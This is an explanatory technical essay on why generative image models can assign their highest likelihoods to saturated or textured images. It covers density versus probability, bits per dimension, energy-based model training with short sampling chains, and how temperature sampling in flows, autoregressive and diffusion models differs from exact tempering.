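# Why the most likely images of generative models can be saturated and textured, and what this means for likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection

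## What does it mean for an image to be likely under a model?

A generative image model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of pictures and can then produce new ones. Many of these models can also take any picture and return a number for how likely it is. Training raises that number for the pictures in the collection, but a model trained on photographs often gives its highest values to other kinds of images. *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) reported that the most likely images under such models tend to be heavily saturated and textured. Other researchers have found that blank or cartoon-like pictures rank highest. A related practical problem is that a detector that flags images of low likelihood can miss pictures of an entirely different kind from those in the training set. Both findings depend on what the number measures,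 which is usually not a probability.

### Density and probability

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can be stored as a list of 3,072 numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Most of the models discussed here define a density over that space, which is a function p(x) that gives every image x a value of zero or more and integrates to one over the whole space. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at a single point cannot be interpreted as a probability. To get a probability, one has to integrate the density over a region of images.

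Most of a distribution's probability can lie where its density is low. Suppose the density on a line is 100 along a stretch of length 0.001 and 1 along a stretch of length 0.9. The first stretch holds a probability of 0.1 and the second holds 0.9. In thousands of dimensions, the volumes differ far more than this, and the region that holds nearly all the probability, called the typical set, need not contain the point of highest density.

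The log-likelihood of an image is the logarithm of the density (or, for some models, the probability) that a trained model gives it. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network until the average log-likelihood of the training images is as high as possible. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution p lies from the true distribution p*:

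KL = average over real images of [log p*(x) − log p(x)]

The first term does not depend on the model, so only the second matters in training. Its average is taken only over real images, so training heavily penalizes a model for giving a real photograph almost no density. It penalizes density on anything else only indirectly, because total probability is fixed at one and density placed elsewhere leaves less for real photographs. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates the effect by fitting a single bell curve to data from a mixture of several. The maximum-likelihood fit covered all the data but also put a lot of probability where there was no data.

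Each colour value in a digital image is normally an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255, but a probability density is defined over continuous values. A flexible model can therefore place an ever narrower and taller spike on every integer. Test images also consist of integers, so their likelihood rises without limit, even though the model has learned only that pixel values are whole numbers.

The usual remedy, dequantization, is to add a random amount between 0 and 1 to every value before fitting, so that a 17 becomes any number from 17 up to 18. Narrow spikes then miss nearly all the data. Theis and colleagues also show what the noisy score means. Let Q(x) be the probability that the density puts on the small cube of noisy images that round down to x:

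Q(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du, with every component of u between 0 and 1

The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average log-density on noisy images is never greater than the average of log Q on the original images. Q is a probability and cannot exceed one, so neither average can exceed zero. *Flow++* (2019) uses this bound to explain why a continuous model cannot collapse onto the integers once noise is added.

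### Four families of model

An autoregressive model puts the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The likelihood of the image is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

where D is the number of values. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) the predictions are discrete distributions over the possible pixel values. The product is then a real probability, and no noise is necessary. PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ belong to the same family.

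A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a point of simple noise with the same number of dimensions. The noise has a known density q, usually a Gaussian. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, set out the change-of-variables formula, which in logarithms reads

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

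Here J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches a small neighbourhood of x. If f stretches the neighbourhood a lot, the probability of a large patch of noise has to fit into a small patch of images, so the density there is high. An image can therefore have a high likelihood because f maps it near the centre of the noise distribution, or because f stretches its neighbourhood. In a constant-volume flow, the second term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) is a flow without that restriction, and many of the experiments on unfamiliar images use it.

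An energy-based model (EBM) has a network that computes a single number for each image, the energy E(x), with low energy meaning high density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the integral of exp(−E) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to one. Du and Mordatch trained their EBM by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of images sampled from the model. They drew those samples with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that lowers its energy and adds a little noise at each step. This training does not require Z, but computing an image's likelihood does. Du and Mordatch tried to estimate Z for natural images with over 300,000 sampling chains, which took more than two days, and their upper and lower estimates were still very far apart. The ratio of image a's density to image b's is exp(E(b) − E(a)), in which Z cancels,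 so an EBM can rank images by likelihood without Z.

That obstacle has since become smaller. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) trains one energy function on images at every noise level and makes its values consistent across those levels. At the heaviest noise, the distribution is almost exactly a Gaussian, whose normalizing constant is known, and this consistency makes it possible to use that constant to normalize the density of clean images. The resulting log-density estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise whose strength varies by direction.

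A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. In training, random noise gradually destroys the images, and the network learns the score at each noise level, meaning the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that the random process has a deterministic counterpart with the same density at every noise level. They call it the probability-flow equation. It gives each image a velocity v, and one can follow an image x along its path until it ends as noise x(T), adding up the expansion on the way:

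log p(x) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫ div v(x(t), t) dt, from t = 0 to T

where p_T is the density of the noise and the divergence, div v, is the rate at which a small neighbourhood expands. This is the bookkeeping of a normalizing flow with infinitely many small layers. The alternative is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which one can compute from the denoising errors. The two routes need not agree, since an imperfect network makes the random sampler and its deterministic counterpart into slightly different distributions. For the random version, according to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022), nobody can evaluate the density exactly at a given image.

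### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods of images are large numbers, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower score means a more likely image. For a discrete model, Theis and colleagues explain, the score is the average number of bits per value that an ideal lossless compressor would need if it used the model. A model that treats all 8-bit images as equally likely scores 8. If the software has rescaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, each integer occupies a bin of width 1/256, and converting the density to a probability adds 8 bits per dimension to the score.

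Dividing by the number of dimensions makes large differences in density look small. If one 32 by 32 colour image has 3 bits per dimension and another has 4, their base-2 log-densities are −9,216 and −12,288. The first image's density is then 2 to the power 3,072 times that of the second, a factor with 925 digits. A gap of 0.01 bits per dimension, which would look negligible in a published comparison, corresponds to a factor of nearly 1.8 billion.

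By the same arithmetic, a model can have an excellent average score on photographs and still put nearly all its probability elsewhere. Theis and colleagues mix an excellent model with white noise, so that 99 samples in 100 are static. The mixture's log-likelihood on any image is lower than the original model's by at most the logarithm of 100, which is about 6.6 bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per dimension for an image with 3,072 values.

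Comparisons between families need care as well. Guth and colleagues collected published figures for ImageNet64, a large set of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels:

| Model | Family | Bits per dimension | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | normalizing flow | 3.81 | exact density |
| PixelCNN | autoregressive | 3.57 | exact discrete probability |
| VDM | diffusion | 3.40 | upper bound |
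| Guth and colleagues' model | energy-based | 3.36 | estimate |
| TarFlow | normalizing flow | 2.99 | exact density |

Guth and colleagues warn that image preparation, the conversion from density to probability and the type of estimate can shift such figures by half a bit or more. Adding noise was enough to raise the figure in *PixelCNN++* (2017), where the same settings gave 2.92 bits per dimension on small photographs when the network modelled the integers directly and 3.11 when it modelled noisy values. For DDPM, an early diffusion model, the lower bound on log-likelihood gave an upper limit of 3.70 or 3.75 bits per dimension, depending on the training objective. Song and colleagues obtained 3.28 with the probability-flow equation, but they used noisy values, whereas the bound was computed on integers. Differences between images are much safer to interpret when they come from one model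 and one procedure.

### Likelihood as a detector

If density is high where training data are common, low density should signal an unfamiliar input. Images from a source other than the training distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD, and we can try to detect them by flagging every image whose density falls below a chosen threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Bishop. The reasoning is that a classifier has probably had too few examples from a low-density region to make a reliable decision there, so it should decline to make one.

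Any threshold trades missed OOD images against false alarms. To judge the score independently of the threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random OOD one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank the two the wrong way round. In Du and Mordatch's results, with small photographs as the familiar images, Glow and PixelCNN++ scored 1.0 against random noise and 0.0 against images of one flat colour. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so researchers can compute it for an EBM without knowing Z.

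The photographs in that test came from CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 colour pictures of animals and vehicles. It is usually paired with SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers at the same size. The sizes must match because densities over spaces of different dimension are not comparable. The two sets look very different to a person, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

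### Modes, saturation and texture

A mode is an image at which the density is at a maximum. A local mode has a higher density than the images near it, and the global mode has the highest density of all images. A 3,072-dimensional space is too large to search completely, so researchers generally base claims about modes on adjusting a starting image to increase its density, or on sampling at a low temperature, which is meant to favour high-density images. Neither method can show that an image is the global mode.

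"Saturated" has two meanings that are easily confused. For colour, it means vivid, with a pixel's red, green and blue values far apart. In signal processing, it means that a value has reached the end of its range, here 0 or 255. A pixel with red at 200 and the other two channels at 40 is saturated only in the first sense. Pure white, with all three channels at 255, is saturated only in the second. Pure red, at 255, 0 and 0, is saturated in both. The distinction matters because high likelihood for vivid colours and high likelihood for extreme pixel values could have different causes.

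Texture means a local pattern repeated over an area, like gravel or woven cloth, with no object or overall layout. An image can be all texture and still have dull colours, so evidence of texture is not evidence of saturation, or vice versa. Du and Mordatch describe high-likelihood images as saturated and textured without defining or measuring either property.

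## Where does the claim that likely images are saturated and textured come from?

The claim comes from one paragraph and one figure in an appendix to a paper by Du and Mordatch. Images from their energy-based model became more saturated when they ran Langevin sampling for many steps, which they attributed to long runs converging on high-likelihood modes. They wrote more generally that in likelihood models trained on real datasets, such modes are "often very texture based and heavily saturated".

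Du and Mordatch directly observed saturated, textured likely images in their own model, but they give little evidence that the pattern extends to other likelihood models. They point to the trouble that likelihood models have with unfamiliar images, and they show samples from Glow at high and low temperatures. In the caption, they equate the low-temperature samples with the high-likelihood mode, which is an assumption rather than a result. They give no measurements with the figure and show no matching figure for PixelCNN++ or any other likelihood model.

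Another remark in the same appendix fits poorly with the claim that likely images are textured. Du and Mordatch write that as sampling continues, much of the background typically disappears and a single central object remains. A picture of one object on an empty background is not a texture. So even for their own model, the evidence for saturation is better than the evidence for texture.

### How the energy-based model learns

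Whether long runs reveal anything about likelihood depends on how the model was trained. The maximum-likelihood loss for a real image x is E(x) + log Z. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights is

gradient = average of ∇E over real images − average of ∇E over samples from the model

The second average comes from log Z. Each training step moves the weights against this gradient, which lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the model's samples. If the model matches the data exactly, the two averages cancel and learning stops.

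The second average is the hard part, because it requires fair samples from the model. Du and Mordatch approximate them with short chains. For each training step on CIFAR-10 they take 128 photographs and 128 starting images. A starting image comes from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples with a probability of 95%, and otherwise it is uniform noise. They then update each starting image 60 times:

x ← x − 10 ∇E(x) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005

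Here ∇E(x) is the gradient with respect to the pixels, which range from 0 to 1, and they clip each component of the gradient at 0.01. They then update the network and add the new images to the buffer. Only one in 20 starting images is fresh noise, so the average chain accumulates about 1,200 steps over many rounds, although the network changes between rounds.

In theory, the noise determines the size of the gradient step. A chain that samples from exp(−E)/Z with noise of standard deviation σ should move by σ²/2 times the gradient, which here would be 0.0000125 times the gradient instead of 10 times. The larger step makes the chain behave roughly as if it were sampling from exp(−E/T), with

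T = σ² / (2 × step size) = 0.000025 / 20 = 0.00000125

This figure suggests that Du and Mordatch's chains mostly move toward lower energy, though they do not report the figure and it does not account for the clipping. They themselves describe the saturated images as "low temperature modes".

Given enough steps, a correct Langevin chain produces fair samples, nearly all of which lie in the typical set rather than near the mode. Saturated images at the end of a long run therefore have two possible explanations. The noise may be too weak to move the chain away from low-energy points that together hold very little probability. Or the model may have put much of its probability on saturated images, in which case it is a poor model of photographs.

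### Chains that never converge

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, argued for the second explanation. They found that running the sampler much longer than in training produced oversaturated images with much lower energy than the data in every earlier model they examined. Their examples include Du and Mordatch's ImageNet model. They also show two networks trained on photographs of flowers, although one, the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, was never meant to represent a density. Short runs of the earlier energy-based models gave realistic images, which may be why the problem had gone unnoticed.

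They also reproduced the effect in their own model. They started long chains at real flower photographs and used the Metropolis–Hastings correction, which accepts or rejects each step so that a coarse step size does not bias the result. The photographs still turned into oversaturated images, which suggests that the problem is in the energy function and not only in careless sampling.

Their account of the cause rests on two properties of a training step. One is the energy difference

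d = average energy of real images − average energy of chain samples

If d is negative, the real images already have lower energy and the update widens the gap, which Nijkamp and colleagues call expansion. If d is positive, the chain samples have lower energy and the update narrows the gap, which they call contraction. They found that training alternates between the two. Expansion tends to make the energy surface steeper, so the chains descend faster and soon reach lower energy than the real images. Contraction then flattens the surface again. This oscillation keeps training stable and is enough to produce good-looking samples.

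The other property is convergence, which means that the chain's samples follow the model's distribution. Samples can look good without it, because training can adjust the steepness of the energy surface until a fixed number of steps turns a starting image into a realistic one. When chains started from noise and used weak Langevin noise, the average step length times the number of steps was about equal to the average distance between a noise image and a real one, and the paths were almost straight. Allowing more steps did not help, because the steps became proportionally shorter.

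Training raises the energy only where the chains end. If a region of even lower energy lies beyond those points, the chains never reach it, so training does not correct it. This may also explain why the images are saturated in particular, although Nijkamp and colleagues do not test the idea. A straight path from noise to a photograph leads, on average, from mid-grey towards the photograph's colours and contrasts. A chain that continued in the same direction would exaggerate both until the pixel values reached their limits.

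The two properties also undermine a check by Du and Mordatch, who compared the energies of their chain samples with those of training photographs, found similar distributions, and took this as evidence that the chains were sampling from the model. Similar energies only mean that d is close to zero, and Nijkamp and colleagues show that this happens whether or not the chains converge.

A companion paper gives a more theoretical account. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, consider an energy of the form E(x) = −θ·h(x), where h(x) is a fixed list of image features and training adjusts only the weights θ. The maximum-likelihood fit is the one for which the model's average features equal those of the data:

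average of h under the model = average of h over real images

Training with chains of K steps enforces this equality for the images that the chain produces after K steps, not for the model itself. The model's own distribution can be far from the maximum-likelihood fit and can have much lower entropy, with its probability concentrated in a much smaller region. The paper calls the short chain a "wrong sampler of a wrong model" and proposes keeping it as an image generator while discarding the energy function. This works for generating images, but ranking them by likelihood requires the energy function.

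In the 2020 paper, Nijkamp and colleagues try to repair the energy function instead. They kept 10,000 persistent chains, which they started from noise and never reset, and ran 100 of them for 500 steps at each update. They set the noise level σ to 0.015 for pixel values between −1 and 1, only slightly above Du and Mordatch's, which would be 0.01 on that scale. More importantly, they set the gradient step to σ²/2, as the theory requires, so the energy surface had to become steep enough to balance the noise. They recommend noise that roughly matches the standard deviation of the data in its most tightly constrained direction. They found that with much weaker noise, training with persistent chains tends to flatten the energy function to a constant. Du and Mordatch had prevented this by occasionally restarting chains from noise.

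For the repair, Nijkamp and colleagues also replaced Adam, the usual optimizer, with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, because Adam seemed to interfere with learning realistic long-run samples. Starting every chain from fresh noise would have required about 20,000 steps per update instead of 500.

With these settings, long chains started from flower photographs kept producing realistic images. Nijkamp and colleagues grouped the model's low-energy images by how easily a chain could move between them, and the groups matched recognizable kinds of picture. They also tested converged and unconverged training on two-dimensional data, where the true density is known. The unconverged model's short chains produced samples resembling the data, but its learned density was concentrated in a few sharp peaks. Converged training recovered the true density closely.

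Saturation in an energy-based model can therefore be a training defect, and the saturated images in Du and Mordatch's appendix are weak evidence about likelihood in general. However, Nijkamp and colleagues judged the images by eye, and their chains stayed near the starting images rather than moving freely between distant modes. They did not look for the single most likely image, which could still be odd. Their diagnosis also cannot apply to Glow, which is trained without sampling chains, so if high-density images under Glow are saturated too, there must be another cause.

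### Why texture?

Early energy-based models of images were designed to represent textures. The best known is FRAME (Filters, Random field, And Maximum Entropy), which Zhu, Wu and Mumford published in 1998. It applies hand-picked filters at every position of a sample texture and records how often each strength of response occurs. The model is the highest-entropy distribution that reproduces these statistics. *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (2017) describes FRAME as a way to make new textures with similar filter statistics.

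These statistics leave out where in the image a response occurred. This is an advantage for a texture model, but it could be a weakness for a model of photographs. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) states that textures are stationary by definition, meaning that their statistics are the same everywhere, and that a texture model therefore has to ignore spatial information.

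Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, replaced the hand-picked filters with a convolutional network trained from scratch and called the result a hierarchical version of FRAME. In its basic form, the log-density of an image x is

log p(x) = Σ F_k(x, s), over all filters k and positions s, − ‖x‖²/2 + constant

where F_k(x, s) is the response of filter k at position s, and the squared term comes from a reference distribution of Gaussian white noise. Trained on a single picture of a texture, this model generated new samples of the same texture. To generate objects, Xie and colleagues replaced the sum over positions with one top-level filter that covered the whole image, and they trained the network on about ten aligned pictures per category. *Learning Energy-based Spatial-Temporal Generative ConvNets for Dynamic Patterns* (2019) makes a similar change for video: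 where a motion is not stationary in time, the top filters span the whole time axis.

Xie and colleagues also derived what a local mode of such a model looks like. Their network uses rectified linear units, each of which outputs zero or a linear function of its input. As long as the same units stay active, the summed response is a linear function of the image:

Σ F_k(x, s) = a + ⟨x, B⟩

B is an image made of copies of the network's filter patterns, placed wherever the corresponding units are active. Adding −‖x‖²/2 turns the density in that region into part of a Gaussian centred on B, so at a local mode, x must equal its own B. A local mode is therefore an overlay of the patterns that the network detects in it. With the sum over positions, those patterns are local and can occur anywhere, whereas a top filter that covers the whole image can fix their arrangement.

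The same derivation suggests a second reason for saturation. Xie and colleagues note that without the Gaussian term, the density cannot be normalized. If the summed response keeps growing as a pattern's contrast increases, only the Gaussian's squared term eventually stops the density from rising. Du and Mordatch's model has no such term. Its training penalizes large energies, but only for training photographs and chain samples. Elsewhere, contrast may be limited only by the pixel range.

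Du and Mordatch's network also resembles the texture version in that it sums each feature over all positions, shortly before computing the energy. A pattern that lowers the energy in one place could lower it again wherever it recurs, so an image tiled with that pattern could have lower energy than a photograph that contains it once. This explanation is an inference from the architecture, and neither Du and Mordatch nor Nijkamp and colleagues propose or test it. One test would be to change only the final sum and compare the low-energy images.

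The sum may not be enough on its own. Before Du and Mordatch's network adds up its features, its layers reduce a 32 by 32 image to a 4 by 4 grid, and each of the 16 positions can respond to most of the picture. Such features could detect and penalize a pattern that merely repeats. However, Nijkamp and colleagues found that layers connecting distant parts of the image seemed to make their converged samples more realistic. This fits the idea that purely local features are a handicap, but they mention the finding only as a practical tip.

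*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a much larger model, a transformer that computes an energy at each of three depths and adds them. Samples drawn using only the earliest energy had local texture but no global structure. Those from the middle energy captured the layout of objects without fine detail, and those from the last preserved only coarse content. Samples from the sum had the texture, layout and coarse content together. So samples are textured when low energy depends only on shallow features. A trained network that relies mainly on such features in some region of image space could have textured modes there, even if it has deeper layers.

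### Long runs in recent models

Short chains are still common. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes very short, periodically restarted chains as a successful way to reduce the computation needed for sampling. It also notes that chains of finite length do not follow the model's distribution, and that the distribution they would eventually reach does not match the data. Other energy-based models, such as the one by Guth and colleagues, learn from noisy versions of real images instead of their own samples, so unconverged training chains cannot distort them.

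Lee and colleagues trained theirs with chains of 40 steps. Their paper is a useful test because they also report results for longer chains. The table gives their results for 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. A higher Inception Score indicates more recognizable images. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the model covers.

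| Sampling steps | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 106.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 176.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 221.1 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Lengthening the chains up to 60 steps removes leftover noise and improves the FID. Beyond 60 steps, the images become more recognizable but less varied, which Lee and colleagues attribute to samples concentrating on high-density modes. They describe the images from their longest runs, of 120 steps, as sharper and more typical of their class. They do not report saturation or texture replacing objects.

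Like Du and Mordatch's, their sampler takes gradient steps far larger than the noise would justify. With a step size of 500 and noise of 0.05, the formula above gives a temperature of 0.0000025. They also acknowledge, as Nijkamp and colleagues had found, that the training error is largest when the chains fail to reach the model's low-energy regions. To counteract this, they add one loss term that pushes the chains towards low energy and another that keeps the samples diverse.

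The experiment is a weak test of the older claim for two reasons. First, a run of 120 steps is only three times the training length, while Nijkamp and colleagues were concerned with chains long enough to settle. Second, the model works on a compressed representation from a separate autoencoder rather than on pixels, and Lee and colleagues cap the size of that representation at a limit that more than 99.99% of training images fall within. The cap keeps the chains away from extreme values, so saturated images might have lower energy in this model too without ever appearing in its samples.

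## Does low-temperature sampling show the mode?

Low-temperature samples do not always show a model's mode, although Du and Mordatch took Glow's as pictures of its high-likelihood mode. Lowering the temperature should produce a distribution in which high-density images are more common. But researchers use the word "temperature" for a different operation in each family of models, and most of these operations do not produce that distribution. The sample at temperature zero is exactly the global mode in one special case, a constant-volume flow, but in other models it can be a different image.

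### What temperature ought to do

For a model with density p(x), the tempered density at temperature T is

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Z_T

where Z_T is the constant that makes the result integrate to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, density ratios grow, so an image with three times the density of another has nine times its density at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability gathers ever more tightly around the global mode.

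Tempering also moves probability between regions. In the earlier example of a density on a line, the short stretch had 100 times the density of the long one but only a tenth of the probability. At T = 0.5, the two densities become 10,000 and 1 before normalization, and the short stretch holds 92% of the probability. A small region of very likely images can therefore come to supply most of the samples as the temperature falls, even if the model rarely produced such images at T = 1.

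At any temperature above zero, even a perfect sampler will usually miss the mode. For example, the mode of a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each dimension is its centre, but samples lie at a distance of about 55 from it. At T = 0.5, the distance is still about 39.

An energy-based model is in principle the easiest to temper, since one only has to divide the energy by T, but sampling from the result is difficult. Nijkamp and colleagues found that short chains may not reach the model's own distribution even at T = 1. At lower temperatures, a chain has more trouble crossing between separate low-energy regions.

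### Normalizing flows

To generate an image, a flow draws noise z from a standard Gaussian q and runs the network backwards. The usual way to lower the temperature is to multiply z by a factor T first. Fadel, Mair and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Interpolation in Normalizing Flows*, derive what this does to the noise. Raising the Gaussian density to the power 1/T² gives

q(z)^(1/T²) ∝ exp(−‖z‖² / (2T²))

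which is a Gaussian with standard deviation T. A flow's T therefore corresponds to a temperature of T² in the definition above, so a setting of 0.7 means 0.49. Not everyone follows this convention. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2020), in *SRFlow*, use "temperature" for the variance of the noise, so their setting of 0.8 shrinks the noise by a factor of only 0.89.

The density of the images depends on the volume change as well as on the noise. By the change-of-variables formula, shrinking the noise gives an image x the log-density

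(1/T²) log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)| + constant

whereas exact tempering would give

(1/T²) [log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|] + constant

Shrinking the noise sharpens the first term but does not change the second. The two expressions describe the same distribution only if the flow has constant volume.

A flow with a single dimension shows what can go wrong. Let z be standard normal and let x = exp(z). The density of x is

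p(x) = exp(−(ln x)² / 2) / (x √(2π))

The centre of the noise, z = 0, gives x = 1, where the density is 0.40. But the exponential squeezes negative values of z into a short interval, which raises the density there. The mode is at z = −1, or x = 0.37, where the density is 0.66. As T falls to zero, shrinking the noise therefore concentrates the samples at x = 1 instead of at the mode. Exact tempering, which raises the density to the power 1/T², would give z a Gaussian distribution with mean T² − 1 and standard deviation T. At T = 0.7, the median of x would be 0.60 under exact tempering, but it stays at 1 when the noise is shrunk.

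In one dimension, the temperature-zero sample has 61% of the mode's density. If a flow transformed 3,072 independent values this way, the mode's density would be about 10^667 times that of the temperature-zero image.

In *Glow*, Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) say that shrinking the noise gives samples at temperature T for additive coupling layers. They are right to restrict the method to this case, but they print the wrong exponent. They write that sampling at temperature T means sampling from p(x) to the power T², which would flatten the distribution for T below 1 instead of sharpening it. The power should be 1/T². Fadel and colleagues print −T² in two places, but their derivation uses 1/T².

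A coupling layer leaves half of the values unchanged and feeds them to a network that computes how to modify the other half. An additive layer only shifts the other half, which preserves volume. An affine layer also multiplies it by factors that depend on the image, so the volume change varies from image to image. Glow's remaining layers rescale and mix the colour and feature channels in the same way for every image. An additive Glow with a fixed Gaussian as its noise is therefore a constant-volume flow, while an affine Glow is not.

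Kingma and Dhariwal used both additive and affine models. Their high-resolution faces and bedroom scenes came from additive models, so shrinking the noise did temper those densities. Their likelihood results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came from affine models. They used the same settings for the class-conditional samples shown at a temperature of 0.75, so those samples do not follow the tempered density. The low-temperature Glow samples in Du and Mordatch's figure support the figure's caption only if they came from an additive model.

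In a constant-volume flow, the noise z = 0 decodes to the global mode, so no search is needed. A sample's log-density is ‖z‖²/2 below the mode's, a gap that averages T²d/2 for d dimensions at temperature T. At T = 1, the average sample is 0.72 bits per dimension less likely than the mode. At T = 0.7, which Kingma and Dhariwal chose as the best compromise between quality and diversity, the gap is still 0.35 bits per dimension, about half the gap at T = 1.

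Fadel and colleagues show the image that a Glow trained on celebrity faces produces at z = 0. This "mean face", as they call it, has a shine on the forehead and a white background. If their model has additive layers, like Kingma and Dhariwal's face model, then its global mode is this face, not a texture or an abstract pattern.

The same features appear well away from z = 0. When Fadel and colleagues interpolated linearly between the noise codes of real photographs of two women, the images in the middle had the mouth and forehead shine of the mean face, which neither woman had. The midpoint between two independent standard Gaussian points follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.71, so these images should resemble samples at the temperature that Kingma and Dhariwal recommend.

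### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model generates an image one value at a time, and the usual temperature acts on each value separately. *Pixel Recursive Super Resolution* (Dahl, Norouzi and Shlens, 2017) applies a temperature T by raising the predicted probabilities for the next value to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. As T approaches 0, this becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next value.

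Greedy decoding can miss the mode even in an image of two pixels. Suppose the first pixel is black with probability 0.6 and white with probability 0.4. After black, the second pixel has ten equally likely values, so each pair that starts with black has probability 0.06. After white, one value has probability 0.9, so that pair has probability 0.36 and is the mode. Greedy decoding picks black first, so it ends on a pair that is one sixth as likely as the mode.

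Tempering each choice separately has the same flaw at intermediate temperatures. At T = 0.5, it raises the chance of a black first pixel from 60% to 69%. Exact tempering squares the probability of each complete pair before normalizing, which lowers the chance of black to about 22%. The results differ because exact tempering also depends on how concentrated the later choices are. Exact tempering of a real image would require summing the tempered probabilities of every possible continuation at every step, and a 32 by 32 colour image has far too many continuations for that.

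This suggests that greedy decoding is biased against images that start with a slightly less probable choice, even if everything after it would be highly predictable. The image it finds also depends on the order of the pixels, unlike the mode of a given distribution.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model has two obvious places to apply a temperature T. At each step, the sampler uses the network's estimate of the noise in the image to compute a slightly cleaner image, then adds a small amount of fresh noise. Noise scaling multiplies the fresh noise by T. Score scaling divides the network's noise estimate by T. Because that estimate is proportional to the negative score, a T below 1 strengthens the pull towards higher density.

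Neither method samples exactly from the tempered density. The sampler passes through a series of noisy distributions, and to end at the tempered density it needs the scores of the tempered density with noise added. Score scaling uses the noisy densities of the original model and tempers those. The order matters, as one can see with a Gaussian. Suppose the clean data have variance s² and the added noise has variance n:

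temper, then add noise: score = −x / (T s² + n)

add noise, then temper: score = −x / (T s² + T n)

The two agree when there is almost no noise. When there is a lot of noise, the second is too strong by a factor of 1/T, because it shrinks the noise as well as the data. The right correction for this Gaussian multiplies the original score by (s² + n) / (T s² + n), which rises from 1 at high noise to 1/T at low noise, so no single factor works at every step.

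Noise scaling causes a different mismatch. For each step, the network learned to denoise images with a certain amount of noise, but the sampler gives it images with less. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls noise scaling a pseudo-temperature and notes that it distorts the distribution at every step.

Dhariwal and Nichol tried both methods on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels in an appendix to *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). The two behaved similarly. Neither gave a substantial improvement in quality or diversity scores, and the samples became blurry and smooth. The samples they show used a temperature of 0.98, so a change of 2% was enough for a visible effect. (Their best samples came from classifier guidance, a different way of reducing diversity.)

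The blur could be an artefact of the mismatch. If the image contains less noise than the network is set to remove, the network may remove fine detail as well, although Dhariwal and Nichol do not test this. But exact tempering at 0.98 could also change the samples drastically. If one image of this size, with 49,152 values, is more likely than another by one bit per dimension, exact tempering at 0.98 multiplies the ratio of their densities by a further factor of 2 to the power 1,003. Smooth images could therefore dominate the samples even at a temperature this close to 1, if they have much higher densities than detailed ones. We cannot tell from the blurry samples which explanation is correct.

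*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* avoids the mismatch by changing the training distribution instead of the sampling steps. It computes a lower bound on the log-likelihood of each CIFAR-10 training image under an existing diffusion model, and from it derives a weight for that image. To turn samples from p into samples from the tempered density, one would weight each by

p(x)^(1/T − 1)

The paper compared weighted training with noise scaling and measured the likelihood of the samples under the original model. Both methods could raise the likelihood, but weighted training lost less quality and diversity for the same increase.

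This is useful evidence that noise scaling, despite its faults, moves in the right direction. But it gives little information about the mode. The method reweights training photographs, so it favours the most likely of them and cannot add weight to an odd image that no photograph resembles. The weights are also extremely uneven. At T = 0.99, a 32 by 32 colour image that is one bit per dimension more likely than another would get about two billion times its weight. Unless one limits the weights or keeps T extremely close to 1, a handful of images would dominate the training.

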